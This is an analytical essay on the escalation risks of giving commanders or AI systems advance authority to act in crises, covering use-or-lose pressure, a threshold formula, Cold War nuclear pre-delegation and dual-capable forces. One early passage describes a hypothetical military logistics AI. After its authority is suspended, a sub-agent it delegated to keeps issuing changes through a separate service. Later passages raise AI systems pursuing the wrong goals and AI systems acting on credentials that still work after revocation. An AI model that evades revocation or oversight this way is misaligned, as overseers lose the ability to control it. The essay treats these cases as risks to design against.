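# Escalation risks from giving AI systems standing authority to act in crises

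## What standing authority is and why it can create pressure to act early

Standing authority is permission, given in advance, to take a specified action under specified conditions without a new order. Military writers usually call it pre-delegation. Before radio, naval captains left port with instructions about what they were allowed to do at sea, because nobody could reach them there. In the 1950s President Eisenhower gave senior American commanders conditional permission to use nuclear weapons. Governments have since given similar permissions to machines, and militaries are now weighing how far to extend them to artificial intelligence (AI).

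In a crisis, whoever holds such a permission may act too soon, or with everything at once, because the means, the access or the permission may be gone later. This incentive is called use-or-lose pressure. It works against crisis stability, the situation in which neither side gains by striking first even when both expect trouble. An AI system with standing authority could also cause a state to escalate without meaning to, in either of the two ways that *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that crosses a line that the other side cared about but the first side did not see.

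### The parts of a standing authority

In a hypothetical case, a defence minister authorises the software that runs a coastal battery to fire interceptors on its own. The minister is the grantor and the software is the holder. The trigger condition, which must be met before the holder may act, is that two separate radars are tracking an incoming missile and headquarters has not answered for ninety seconds. The scope covers missiles in flight within forty kilometres, but not their launchers. The authority expires at midnight on Sunday unless the minister renews it. Revocation, which withdraws the authority, takes one coded radio message. A pause would halt action but leave the authority in place.

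This arrangement has a flaw that is hard to design away. The permission takes effect only if the line to headquarters is dead, but the minister needs a working line to revoke it, so she cannot take it back in the situation for which she gave it. Software adds another difficulty. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent that the system had given part of the job keeps issuing changes through a separate service. On this view, revocation has to reach every delegated process, and independent records have to confirm that it did.

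An AI system that only advises holds no standing authority. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in the Iran war, described such tools when he said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that people would always make the final decision to shoot (Arab News, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of military AI. At the bottom two, the software gathers data or ranks options and a person decides. At the middle level, it carries out constrained tasks while a person watches and may step in. Above that, it selects and carries out actions within a mission that people defined beforehand, and people exercise their authority earlier, when they design and authorise the system.

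Strategists make the same distinction with the terms human "in the loop", where the system acts only after someone approves, and human "on the loop", where it acts unless someone stops it. The second arrangement amounts to standing authority with a human veto.

In practice, the line between advisory systems and systems with standing authority is less firm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons leaves out advisory software, although such software shapes lethal decisions and produces recommendations that people struggle to verify independently. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, adds that systems that can reason about an action can increasingly take it too. The distinction still matters for early action. An advisory system can push a commander to act hastily,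 but its advice has no effect if the link to the commander fails, whereas a system with standing authority can still act.

### Why governments delegate in advance

The usual reason for giving permission in advance is that nobody would have time to discuss it in a crisis. In their 2017 chapter *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers trace American nuclear delegation to the speed of an attack, the surprise an enemy could achieve and the small number of people trained to respond.

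Communications may also fail. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control.

An opening attack may kill the people entitled to give the order. Feaver and Geers compare ways to deal with this. The American line of succession runs from the president through the vice president and congressional leaders to the cabinet, and one nuclear attack could kill or cut off many of them. Few of the survivors would know the war plans. Passing command down the military ranks would have a doubtful legal basis, and if communications returned and then failed again, the country might have several presidents at once. Standing authority keeps the legal power with the elected leader, who can make the permission as narrow as he likes and take back control once communications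 are restored. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network built to survive every imaginable attack would be extremely expensive and might be impossible to build.

Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, makes a different argument, about the quality of the decision. He gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They can err by ignoring a real attacker or by killing harmless people, and no rule removes both risks. Santoro argues that doctrine, law and political leaders should set the balance between these risks beforehand, because operators under stress, with only seconds to decide, will not set it consistently. Critics object that battle presents situations too novel for rules. He replies that one overloaded human is unlikely to do better in a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data.

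That reply is strong against the lone operator but weaker against the choice to hold fire and ask. A person in doubt can make that choice, but a rule removes it once its trigger condition is met. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observes a related limit of human delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which is that a person acting on delegated authority cannot necessarily reproduce the decision a president or cabinet would have reached after consultation. Rules written calmly are better than rules made up in a panic, but their drafters still have to imagine the crisis in advance.

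### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never go off by accident or on anyone else's orders. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Measures that serve one demand tend to undermine the other. For example, a lock that needs a code from the capital stops a rogue officer but also disables the weapon if the capital is destroyed. Scott Sagan, who studied the safety record of nuclear forces, thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands, a judgement that Horowitz and colleagues repeat. Feaver and Geers add a further demand for civilian control, which is stricter for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones.

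Standing authority helps ensure that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed, but it weakens the assurance that they will never be used without authorisation. An officer who must be able to fire after losing all communications needs everything that a valid launch order requires. Coded locks therefore cannot stop him, and he can make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him, so safety depends on his integrity. Feaver and Geers also list problems with drafting the rules. Planners cannot specify the right action for scenarios they can only dimly picture, yet they are very reluctant to give wide latitude over nuclear weapons. Publishing some of the rules helps deterrence, but publishing too much helps the enemy defeat them. Authority also ought to return to civilians as soon as contact resumes, which would be hard to arrange in a fast-moving crisis.

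Arceneaux argues in an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies that states make nuclear use more likely when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

Putting an AI system in the officer's place changes the integrity problem but does not solve it. People throughout today's forces can refuse orders in narrow circumstances, and Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that this dispersed judgement keeps one bad order from becoming a catastrophe. If AI replaced all of them, a single hack, a single insider or one system pursuing the wrong goals could subvert a decisive share of the force. A related hazard is correlated error, in which many units make the same mistake at once because they share software or data. Torges borrows remedies from nuclear command,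 such as authenticating orders, limiting how much of the force any one node can reach and requiring more than one party to authorise its use.

### Where the pressure arises

Feaver and Geers describe how officers with standing authority may want to use a weapon before the enemy destroys it, while civilians might rather accept a tactical loss than widen the war. A machine doesn't feel the officers' fear of losing the weapon, but it may still fire early if the people who set its trigger condition set it low out of that same fear.

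The grantor is under pressure too, because an order activating standing authority has to travel over the same links whose failure the authority is meant to cover. A leader who waits until those links are failing may have waited too long, so leaders are tempted to activate the authority early or widen its scope while there is still time. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most willing to accept risky automation to be those that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) extends the idea to AI permissions in general, with the hypothesis that decision-makers who feel more threatened are more willing to grant riskier permissions. It acknowledges that both steps, from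 conflict to perceived threat and from perceived threat to wider permissions, still need empirical work.

There is at least anecdotal support for this in current policy. According to Semafor, British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and one gave the reason that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes how the push toward autonomy reinforces itself in combat: drone swarms overwhelm human defenders, the defenders respond with more autonomy, and people on both sides can no longer supervise all of it.

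A government that learns its opponent is about to activate a system able to attack without further orders may fear losing its chance to strike, and attack before the system goes live. But standing authority can also make a first strike less attractive. If the authority covers only retaliation after a confirmed attack, and the system holding it can survive that attack, the rival gains less by killing the leadership or cutting its communications. Reducing that gain was the main benefit nuclear planners sought. Authority to act on warning, however, gives the rival a new reason to fear being attacked and, if the system is easy to destroy, a reason to strike first.

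### A threshold for acting early

The strength of the pressure depends on four quantities. Let s be the probability that an attack is coming, and D the damage that the full capability would prevent if the attack came. Let w be the share of the capability that would remain after waiting, and C the harm from acting when no attack was coming.

Acting now averts D if the attack is real and costs C if it is not, so its expected value is sD − (1 − s)C. Waiting averts only wD if the attack is real and costs nothing if it is not, so its expected value is swD. Acting now is better when s(1 − w)D is greater than (1 − s)C. Rearranged, that gives:

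s > C / (C + (1 − w)D)

With C and D both at 100, the threshold is 0.91 when nine-tenths of the capability survives waiting (w = 0.9) and 0.56 when only a fifth survives (w = 0.2). If waiting loses nothing, the threshold is 1 and acting early is never better than waiting. All figures here and in the table are assumptions chosen only to show how the threshold changes.

| Share surviving the wait (w), with D = 100 | Threshold if C = 10 | Threshold if C = 100 | Threshold if C = 1,000 |
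|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

A wasted interceptor belongs in the column for C = 10, where an early shot on thin evidence may be sensible, but a mistaken strike on another country belongs far to the right. Feaver and Geers reach a compatible conclusion without the algebra. They argue that the case for nuclear delegation is stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only for a short time and may do less harm if used without authorisation. Choosing the right column, however, depends on estimating C correctly. In these terms, inadvertent escalation is a mistake about C, in which one side thinks it is taking a minor precaution and the other sees an attack.

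Several things can lower w. The enemy may destroy the weapon, jam the link or close the network vulnerability that gave access. A conventional attack on dual-capable forces, which can deliver either nuclear or conventional weapons, may also eliminate nuclear options. The wider mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors and command links is called entanglement. The holder's permission may also expire or be revoked. If its instructions treat the end of that permission as a loss, a deadline meant as a safeguard becomes a reason to act before it passes. A low w also favours acting on a large scale, because it applies to every missile held in reserve.

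The formula favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the truth will be clear by the end of the wait. It also assumes that the decision-maker's own conduct does not change s. The second assumption is the weaker one when two armed governments are watching each other.

Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, derived a similar threshold for Soviet leaders in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960). He called it the "critical risk", which is the probability of an American strike at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, with both losses measured relative to peace. The two formulas are the same if striking first leads to the same result whether or not an enemy attack was already on the way.

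Ellsberg applied the idea to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. A surprise attack could destroy these missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. American leaders would have more to gain by going first, and leaders on both sides would need less certainty that the other was about to attack before preferring to strike. An AI system that can attack on its own authority, but depends on a server or data link that a rival can disable, would have much the same defect. Ellsberg's remedy was to raise w by making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, for instance by using submarines, without making them much better at striking first.

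### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The rival runs the same calculation, and each side's estimate of s depends on what it expects the other to do. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether fear could multiply in this way between two rational opponents. His later book illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

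Schelling found, surprisingly, that mutual fear does not spiral between two sides that calculate with full information. It either adds nothing to the chance of attack or leads both sides to attack. He gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, and supposes that each side has some known chance of attacking when it should not. With these values, a side does better to attack if the other's chance of attacking is above 0.5. If the chance is 0.2 on each side, both see that restraint is still the better choice. If it is 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other, both attack, the steadier side in self-defence and the other because it expects that attack.

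The spiral appears when decisions depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse, and for a given budget, a setting that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm, which gives its opponent a sound reason to demand less evidence too. Schelling called the arrangement the "rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". A trigger condition in an AI system is this kind of setting, and through it alarm can pass back and forth between two governments even when no officer involved is afraid.

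In the assumed figures above, one side's threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.56, so it now acts on any warning that puts the probability of attack between those values, when before it would have waited. The other side then faces a greater risk of attack, so its own s rises and it moves closer to its threshold without having changed anything itself. Ellsberg suggested, without working the point out, that this interaction matters most when both thresholds are low. In Schelling's model, the pressure is partly offset if the opponent's warning system also becomes more reliable. A mistaken attack is then less likely to achieve surprise and leaves the attacker worse off, which is a reason for caution.

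Both sides would do better with less sensitive alarms, and Schelling considered whether they could agree on them. He even thought that a government might gain by improving its enemy's alert system at its own expense. Such an agreement would be hard to verify because a system's sensitivity depends largely on how much evidence its owners will require in an emergency, which an inspector cannot see by looking at the hardware. Putting that requirement in software does not make it easier to see. A government that has set a cautious trigger therefore has no simple way to prove it, and its rival has reason to plan for a less cautious one.

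## Advance authority for US commanders to use nuclear weapons

General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, the long-range nuclear force, argued as early as 1950 that senior officers needed to be able to act if a Soviet surprise attack destroyed Washington. President Eisenhower accepted a version of this in stages. In March 1956 he asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy on advance authorisation, and late that year he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. He approved general guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. These dates come from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that spent years getting these documents released.

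### What the instructions allowed

The first drafts were broad. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises a version from February 1957 under which a commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. It applied to attacks almost anywhere, but it excluded minor attacks and limited the commander to the number and size of weapons he needed.

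Eisenhower spent much of the next two and a half years tightening the wording (Burr, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, 2001). At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. In November 1959, he asked Thomas Gates, then deputy secretary of defense, to brief the commanders in person so that they would all interpret the instructions the same way.

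A small group of three- and four-star officers held this authority, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Feaver and Geers put their number at up to seven. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared for Strategic Air Command, they could use nuclear weapons "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president. The authority lapsed as soon as they could reach him or his successor.

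What a commander could do depended on who was under attack. The National Security Archive reconstructed the rules from a summary that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Johnson in 1964:

| Situation | Duty to consult the president | What the commander could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or missile submarines about to strike the United States | None | Use nuclear weapons against those military targets, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
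| Soviet attack on US forces overseas | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | The same | Order an attack on Soviet territory (Strategic Air Command) |

The restriction in the second row mattered most for escalation. American leaders thought war with the Soviet Union was most likely to begin overseas, for instance over Berlin. A general losing a battle in Germany could use nuclear weapons against the army in front of him, but he could not use them against the Soviet homeland unless the United States was also under attack.

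The rules were looser in other respects. A commander did not have to consult if doing so would mean losing his command, which in effect wrote use-or-lose pressure into the permission itself. In the overseas case, he could also act while still in contact with Washington if he needed emergency action to avert a catastrophic defeat. The attack did not have to be nuclear. Burr gives the example of Warsaw Pact troops overrunning American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, which would have entitled the European commander to respond with nuclear ones.

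Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that the United States had been attacked, and the text for Strategic Air Command required authentication through procedures that the president had approved. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, however, let a commander assume that an attack on the United States had occurred once he had established that communications were impossible. The prescribed checks are still partly secret, and this version may not have been the final one. If it was, the loss of contact that prevented a commander from asking Washington also counted as his evidence of an attack.

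### How far down the authority went

Eisenhower worried that authority to use nuclear weapons would spread down the chain of command. In December 1958 he told his advisers that commanders must not pass it to subordinates, such as the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

In 1959 and 1960, Daniel Ellsberg, on loan from RAND, toured command posts in the Pacific for a study of nuclear command and control. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, gave him permission to talk to anyone and see anything. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalls learning that Felt had delegated his authority to use nuclear weapons to officers below him, in case they lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii. The links from Hawaii to Washington and to the western Pacific each failed about once a day on average. In a 1977 press report, Papers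 Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve planes, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and who felt that he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China.

Documents support parts of this account. Eisenhower's warning shows that sub-delegation was a real possibility in 1958. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes papers from 1968 that include the Pacific commander among the main holders of advance authority and set out how his "personal authority" would pass to others if he was unavailable. But that was a formal arrangement for replacing a missing commander, whereas Ellsberg described a looser one in which a break in communications was enough for authority to pass. The sixteen documents that the National Security Archive listed in 1998 all originated in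 Washington, so none of them is an order from Felt. The claim that Felt sub-delegated his authority therefore rests on Ellsberg's word. Ellsberg was well placed to know and told much the same story over four decades, but his repeating it doesn't corroborate it.

If Ellsberg was right, the authority reached the officers who had the most reason to fear losing their weapons. He saw fighter-bombers with hydrogen bombs on Okinawa that could take off within ten minutes. Such aircraft were based within range of Russia and China, and he writes that Strategic Air Command considered them so vulnerable and unreliable that it left them out of its calculations for general war until 1961. Little of this force would survive if it waited for an attack, so under the threshold formula, an officer who expected one needed less certainty before acting than a general whose bombers were in Nebraska.

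### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

President Kennedy inherited the arrangement in January 1961. Bundy warned him within days that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Ellsberg had briefed Bundy that month on Felt's sub-delegation. Kennedy let the instructions stand, and they remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Feaver and Geers write that during the missile crisis General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, also had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

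In January 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. The National Security Archive suggests that he may have come to this view because of the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Air Force test-launched an intercontinental missile. But in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the advance authority, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

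In October 1968, Johnson revised the orders, by then code-named Furtherance, in the first large change known from the documents. Burr explains that the earlier version had prescribed a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was killed or missing during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Under the revision, commanders could make a limited response against the appropriate country, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Johnson's advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs, supported the change, and Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told him the old orders were "dangerous."

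The scale of that response came from the general war plan more than from any officer's haste. Planners had designed the plan as one massive attack, with nothing deliberately held in reserve. The revised plan, SIOP-63, let the president spare particular countries, but the 1964 Furtherance instructions apparently gave commanders no explicit option to spare China. For several years, then, a living president could choose a smaller war than the officers acting in his place could. Standing orders tend to become outdated in this way because officials review a leader's own options more regularly than the instructions for his absence.

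### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Without the right code the weapon will not arm, so a crew can guard it, load it and fly with it but cannot set off a nuclear explosion. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* traces the lock's adoption under Kennedy through a June 1962 memorandum on locks for weapons in NATO, a March 1963 decision to give the project the highest national priority, and an August 1963 paper on a lock for the Minuteman missile.

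Such a lock cannot restrain a commander who holds the code, but it restrains the people below him. In 1960 a major with twelve armed planes might have had only his orders and his own judgement to hold him back. If the bombs had been locked, he would have needed someone to give him the code. Sub-delegation would then have required a physical act that superiors could forbid, record or discover. The lock still would not have stopped a commander who mistook an accident for a Soviet strike, because his code would have worked whether or not an attack had taken place.

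Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, said that the Clinton administration quietly rolled back pre-delegation around 1993 but did not retrieve the codes already in military hands. Similarly, an AI system that had lost its authority could still act if its credentials kept working.

### Whether the authority pushed commanders to act early

No commander ever used the authority. One explanation is that trained officers with narrow instructions held back. Burr writes that Eisenhower had great confidence that his commanders would not overstep and set off a catastrophe. Eisenhower also believed that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction, which made the risks of delegation easier to accept.

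The record can't show that he was right, because the main trigger condition, a Soviet attack on the United States or a major American force, never occurred. No commander had to decide whether to fire without the president. Even if Berlin and Cuba count as tests, two crises are a very small sample. If the chance of a commander using his authority were one in five per crisis, two crises would still pass without use 64 per cent of the time, and ten would do so about 11 per cent of the time.

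The communication outages Ellsberg described are somewhat better evidence of restraint, although he cited them to show the danger. If each line failed about once a day, officers in the Pacific lost contact with their superiors hundreds of times a year, and none of them treated an outage as the start of a war. But most outages came on quiet days, when the probability of an attack was close to zero and any sensible officer would have blamed the equipment. An outage during the Cuban crisis would have been much harder to dismiss, and officers could not have learned from routine outages how to interpret it.

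The clearest sign of pressure to strike early comes from LeMay. Feaver and Geers report that in 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. He also believed that he had in practice acquired the authority to use nuclear weapons, whatever the formal position. The 1959 instructions, approved after he had left the command, required an actual attack, not just preparations for one, before anyone could strike Soviet territory. LeMay's remark shows how a commander with advance authority who fears losing his force can read a permission to retaliate as a permission to strike first, though it doesn't show that he would have disobeyed the instructions.

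Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has written on civilian control of nuclear weapons since the early 1990s, and Geers argue that part of the risk is that political leaders and officers come to understand doctrine differently over time. A crisis, they argue, is a disastrous moment to discover this. They also fear that legal control by civilians would very quickly give way to practical control by the military, making retaliation almost automatic, as in the interlocking mobilisations of the First World War or the Soviet "Dead Hand" system.

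Blair's work focuses on the condition of the forces. He showed that a posture of high alert and quick response developed alongside pre-delegation in the 1950s and 1960s and outlasted the Cold War. His studies indicate that pre-delegation itself continued at least into the late 1980s. Under such a posture, even an honest officer could make a mistake, since he might have only minutes to distinguish McNamara's accidental explosion from the start of a war. Of the two accounts, Blair's applies more easily to machines because it does not depend on what the holder of the authority wants.

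The evidence suggests that advance authority lowered the barrier to early nuclear use overseas, where a commander facing defeat could act without asking. LeMay's remark makes it credible that a commander would have been tempted, but it is unknown whether any would have given in.

### Secrecy and the loss of deterrence

Despite his alarm, Ellsberg told KMUW (2017), a public radio station, that delegation was "almost essential" in the nuclear era because of the threat of a decapitating attack, one that kills the leadership before it can order a reply. But delegation can discourage such an attack only if the enemy knows about it.

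American presidents kept this advance authority secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, spoke publicly about the authority, Johnson denied that it existed. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Historians first described the instructions in print in the early 1980s, and the government did not release documents about them until 1998.

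Secrecy sharply reduced the deterrent benefit of advance authority, though perhaps not to nothing, without reducing the danger of a confused commander or a dead telephone line. General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, had told Congress that he held "conditional authority", and Soviet analysts could also read Goldwater's speeches. If the prospect of generals acting alone deterred Soviet leaders from attacking Washington, those leaders were relying on a guess that the president had publicly contradicted.

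Officials had a political reason to keep the instructions secret. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, expected them to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict nuclear use from their soil or even try to expel American forces. But his concern was mainly about nuclear use overseas. Eisenhower could have announced that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Washington whether or not the president survived, while keeping the European rules, the names and the procedures secret. Concealing everything protected the alliance but gave up most of the deterrent value of the provision for retaliation, which could deter only adversaries who knew about it.

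Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. Burr notes that even the people who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear communications could not freely discuss the advance authorisations, although those weaknesses were the reason for them. The weaknesses persisted in 1978, when the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, judged the arrangements for keeping the national leadership alive and in command "critically deficient", according to a Joint Chiefs history that the National Security Archive published. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that American commanders may still have false confidence in their ability to control nuclear operations under attack. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of its delegations in 1976, but it is not publicly known whether any remain in force.

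## Forces that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons

Dual-capable forces, which can deliver nuclear or conventional weapons, make it harder to keep a war conventional even when both sides want to. An enemy has ordinary military reasons to attack these forces, and their owner has ordinary military reasons to use them, but either act can look like the start of a nuclear war. Leaders may then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons early, even if they have not delegated authority to anyone, and this pressure gives them a reason to delegate it.

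States build dual-capable forces, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, partly because one missile for both roles may cost less than two separate missiles. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists five states with dual-capable missiles in service: China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states fly dual-capable aircraft.

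### NATO's fighters and China's DF-26

Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe, and some allied pilots train to drop them from their own countries' aircraft. *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative* (Clapp, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an estimate of 100 to 120 B61-12 bombs at six air bases, two in Italy and one each in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye. According to press reports, American bombs also returned to RAF Lakenheath in England in July 2025. The fighters used for nuclear sharing can also fly conventional missions, and the F-35A is now replacing the Tornado and F-16. Britain plans to buy twelve F-35As and rejoin the nuclear mission in the early 2030s.

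China's DF-26 is a road-mobile ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It can reach all of India, much of Russia, and American bases on Guam and in north-east Asia. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 300 launchers in eight brigades, with two more brigades possibly under construction. The Pentagon counted 18 launchers in 2018. It now estimates that China has 550 of the missiles. China has perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for them, so most DF-26s probably have conventional missions.

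According to some earlier accounts, crews could quickly swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one on China's DF-26 missile, even with the missile on its launcher. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the nuclear role is more restricted, because it requires special hardware, software and personnel. The Pentagon lists three variants of the missile, and China paraded a conventional one, the DF-26D, in September 2025. But one brigade, at Korla in western China, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

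No commander in either force is publicly known to hold standing authority to use nuclear weapons. A NATO nuclear mission needs approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, and the American president must release the bombs. China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Analysts who have reconstructed its alert stages describe one at which designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only after a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body.

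### When a conventional attack destroys nuclear forces

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen explained how a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces without anyone deciding to attack them. His cases came from Cold War Europe. To protect its armies, NATO would have attacked Soviet radars, air defences and airfields. But the radars and air defences also protected the Soviet Union against nuclear bombers, and some of the airfields held nuclear-capable aircraft. In northern waters, a campaign against Soviet submarines could have sunk those carrying nuclear missiles. Posen thought such attacks were likely because military organisations prefer offensive operations, and that they would be hard to interpret in the confusion of war.

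The DF-26 could produce the same problem in a war over Taiwan. Suppose China fires conventional DF-26s at the runways on Guam, and American commanders hunt for the launchers to stop the attacks. They cannot tell which launchers have a nuclear role, and within a week they destroy 150 of the 300. If China had spread its nuclear missions evenly through the force, it would have lost half the launchers for its regional nuclear missiles, although the Americans were trying to protect an airfield. Chinese leaders would see the losses but could only guess at the reason. The threshold formula implies that if they expected to lose the rest the following week, they would need less certainty about American intentions before acting.

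In *Would China Go Nuclear?*, Caitlin Talmadge (2017) argued that an American conventional campaign could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and that wartime perceptions would make the threat look worse. Chinese leaders might reasonably fear that the United States was trying to disarm them with conventional weapons or preparing a nuclear strike. Limited nuclear use could then seem the least bad choice, despite China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Private statements by Chinese officials lend this some support. According to Kristensen and colleagues, officials have told outsiders in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

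Chinese missile troops have practised acting under this kind of pressure. In a November 2021 exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from the published account whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional. Firing before the missiles are lost may be good tactics for a conventional unit, but in a unit with both missions the habit would be dangerous if the safeguards on its nuclear warheads failed.

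NATO's bases are exposed too. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that conventional missiles, cyber disruption or sabotage could disable them early in a war. Heritage has reason to stress this weakness because its paper argues that NATO lacks usable nuclear options, but Clapp also writes that the bases could become priority targets. Losing them would have a limited effect on Washington, because the bombs in Europe make up only about 3 per cent of an American stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads and the submarines at sea would survive. Host governments might feel the loss more sharply because these bombs are the only nuclear weapons on their soil, but those governments cannot order their use.

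James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended Posen's argument from weapons to the systems that direct them. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he pointed out that American early-warning satellites serve both nuclear and conventional operations. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have good reason to attack them, for instance to weaken American missile defences. The United States might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton called misinterpreted warning.

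He also described a "damage-limitation window". American leaders might believe they could reduce the harm from a future nuclear attack by destroying some of the enemy's missiles first, but only while American sensors still worked. As they lost satellites, they would feel pressure to strike before it was too late. This use-or-lose pressure can arise even if all the American weapons are safe, because the United States is losing the information it needs to use them well.

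### When a rival cannot tell what a missile carries

*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) argued that analysts had paid too little attention to ambiguity before launch about whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. A state may mistake a nuclear missile for a conventional one and destroy it, which leads to the losses that Posen feared. It may also mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, conclude that its opponent is about to use nuclear weapons, and strike first. Kristensen and colleagues warn that preparations to fire a conventional DF-26 at an American base could look like preparations for a nuclear attack and provoke such a strike.

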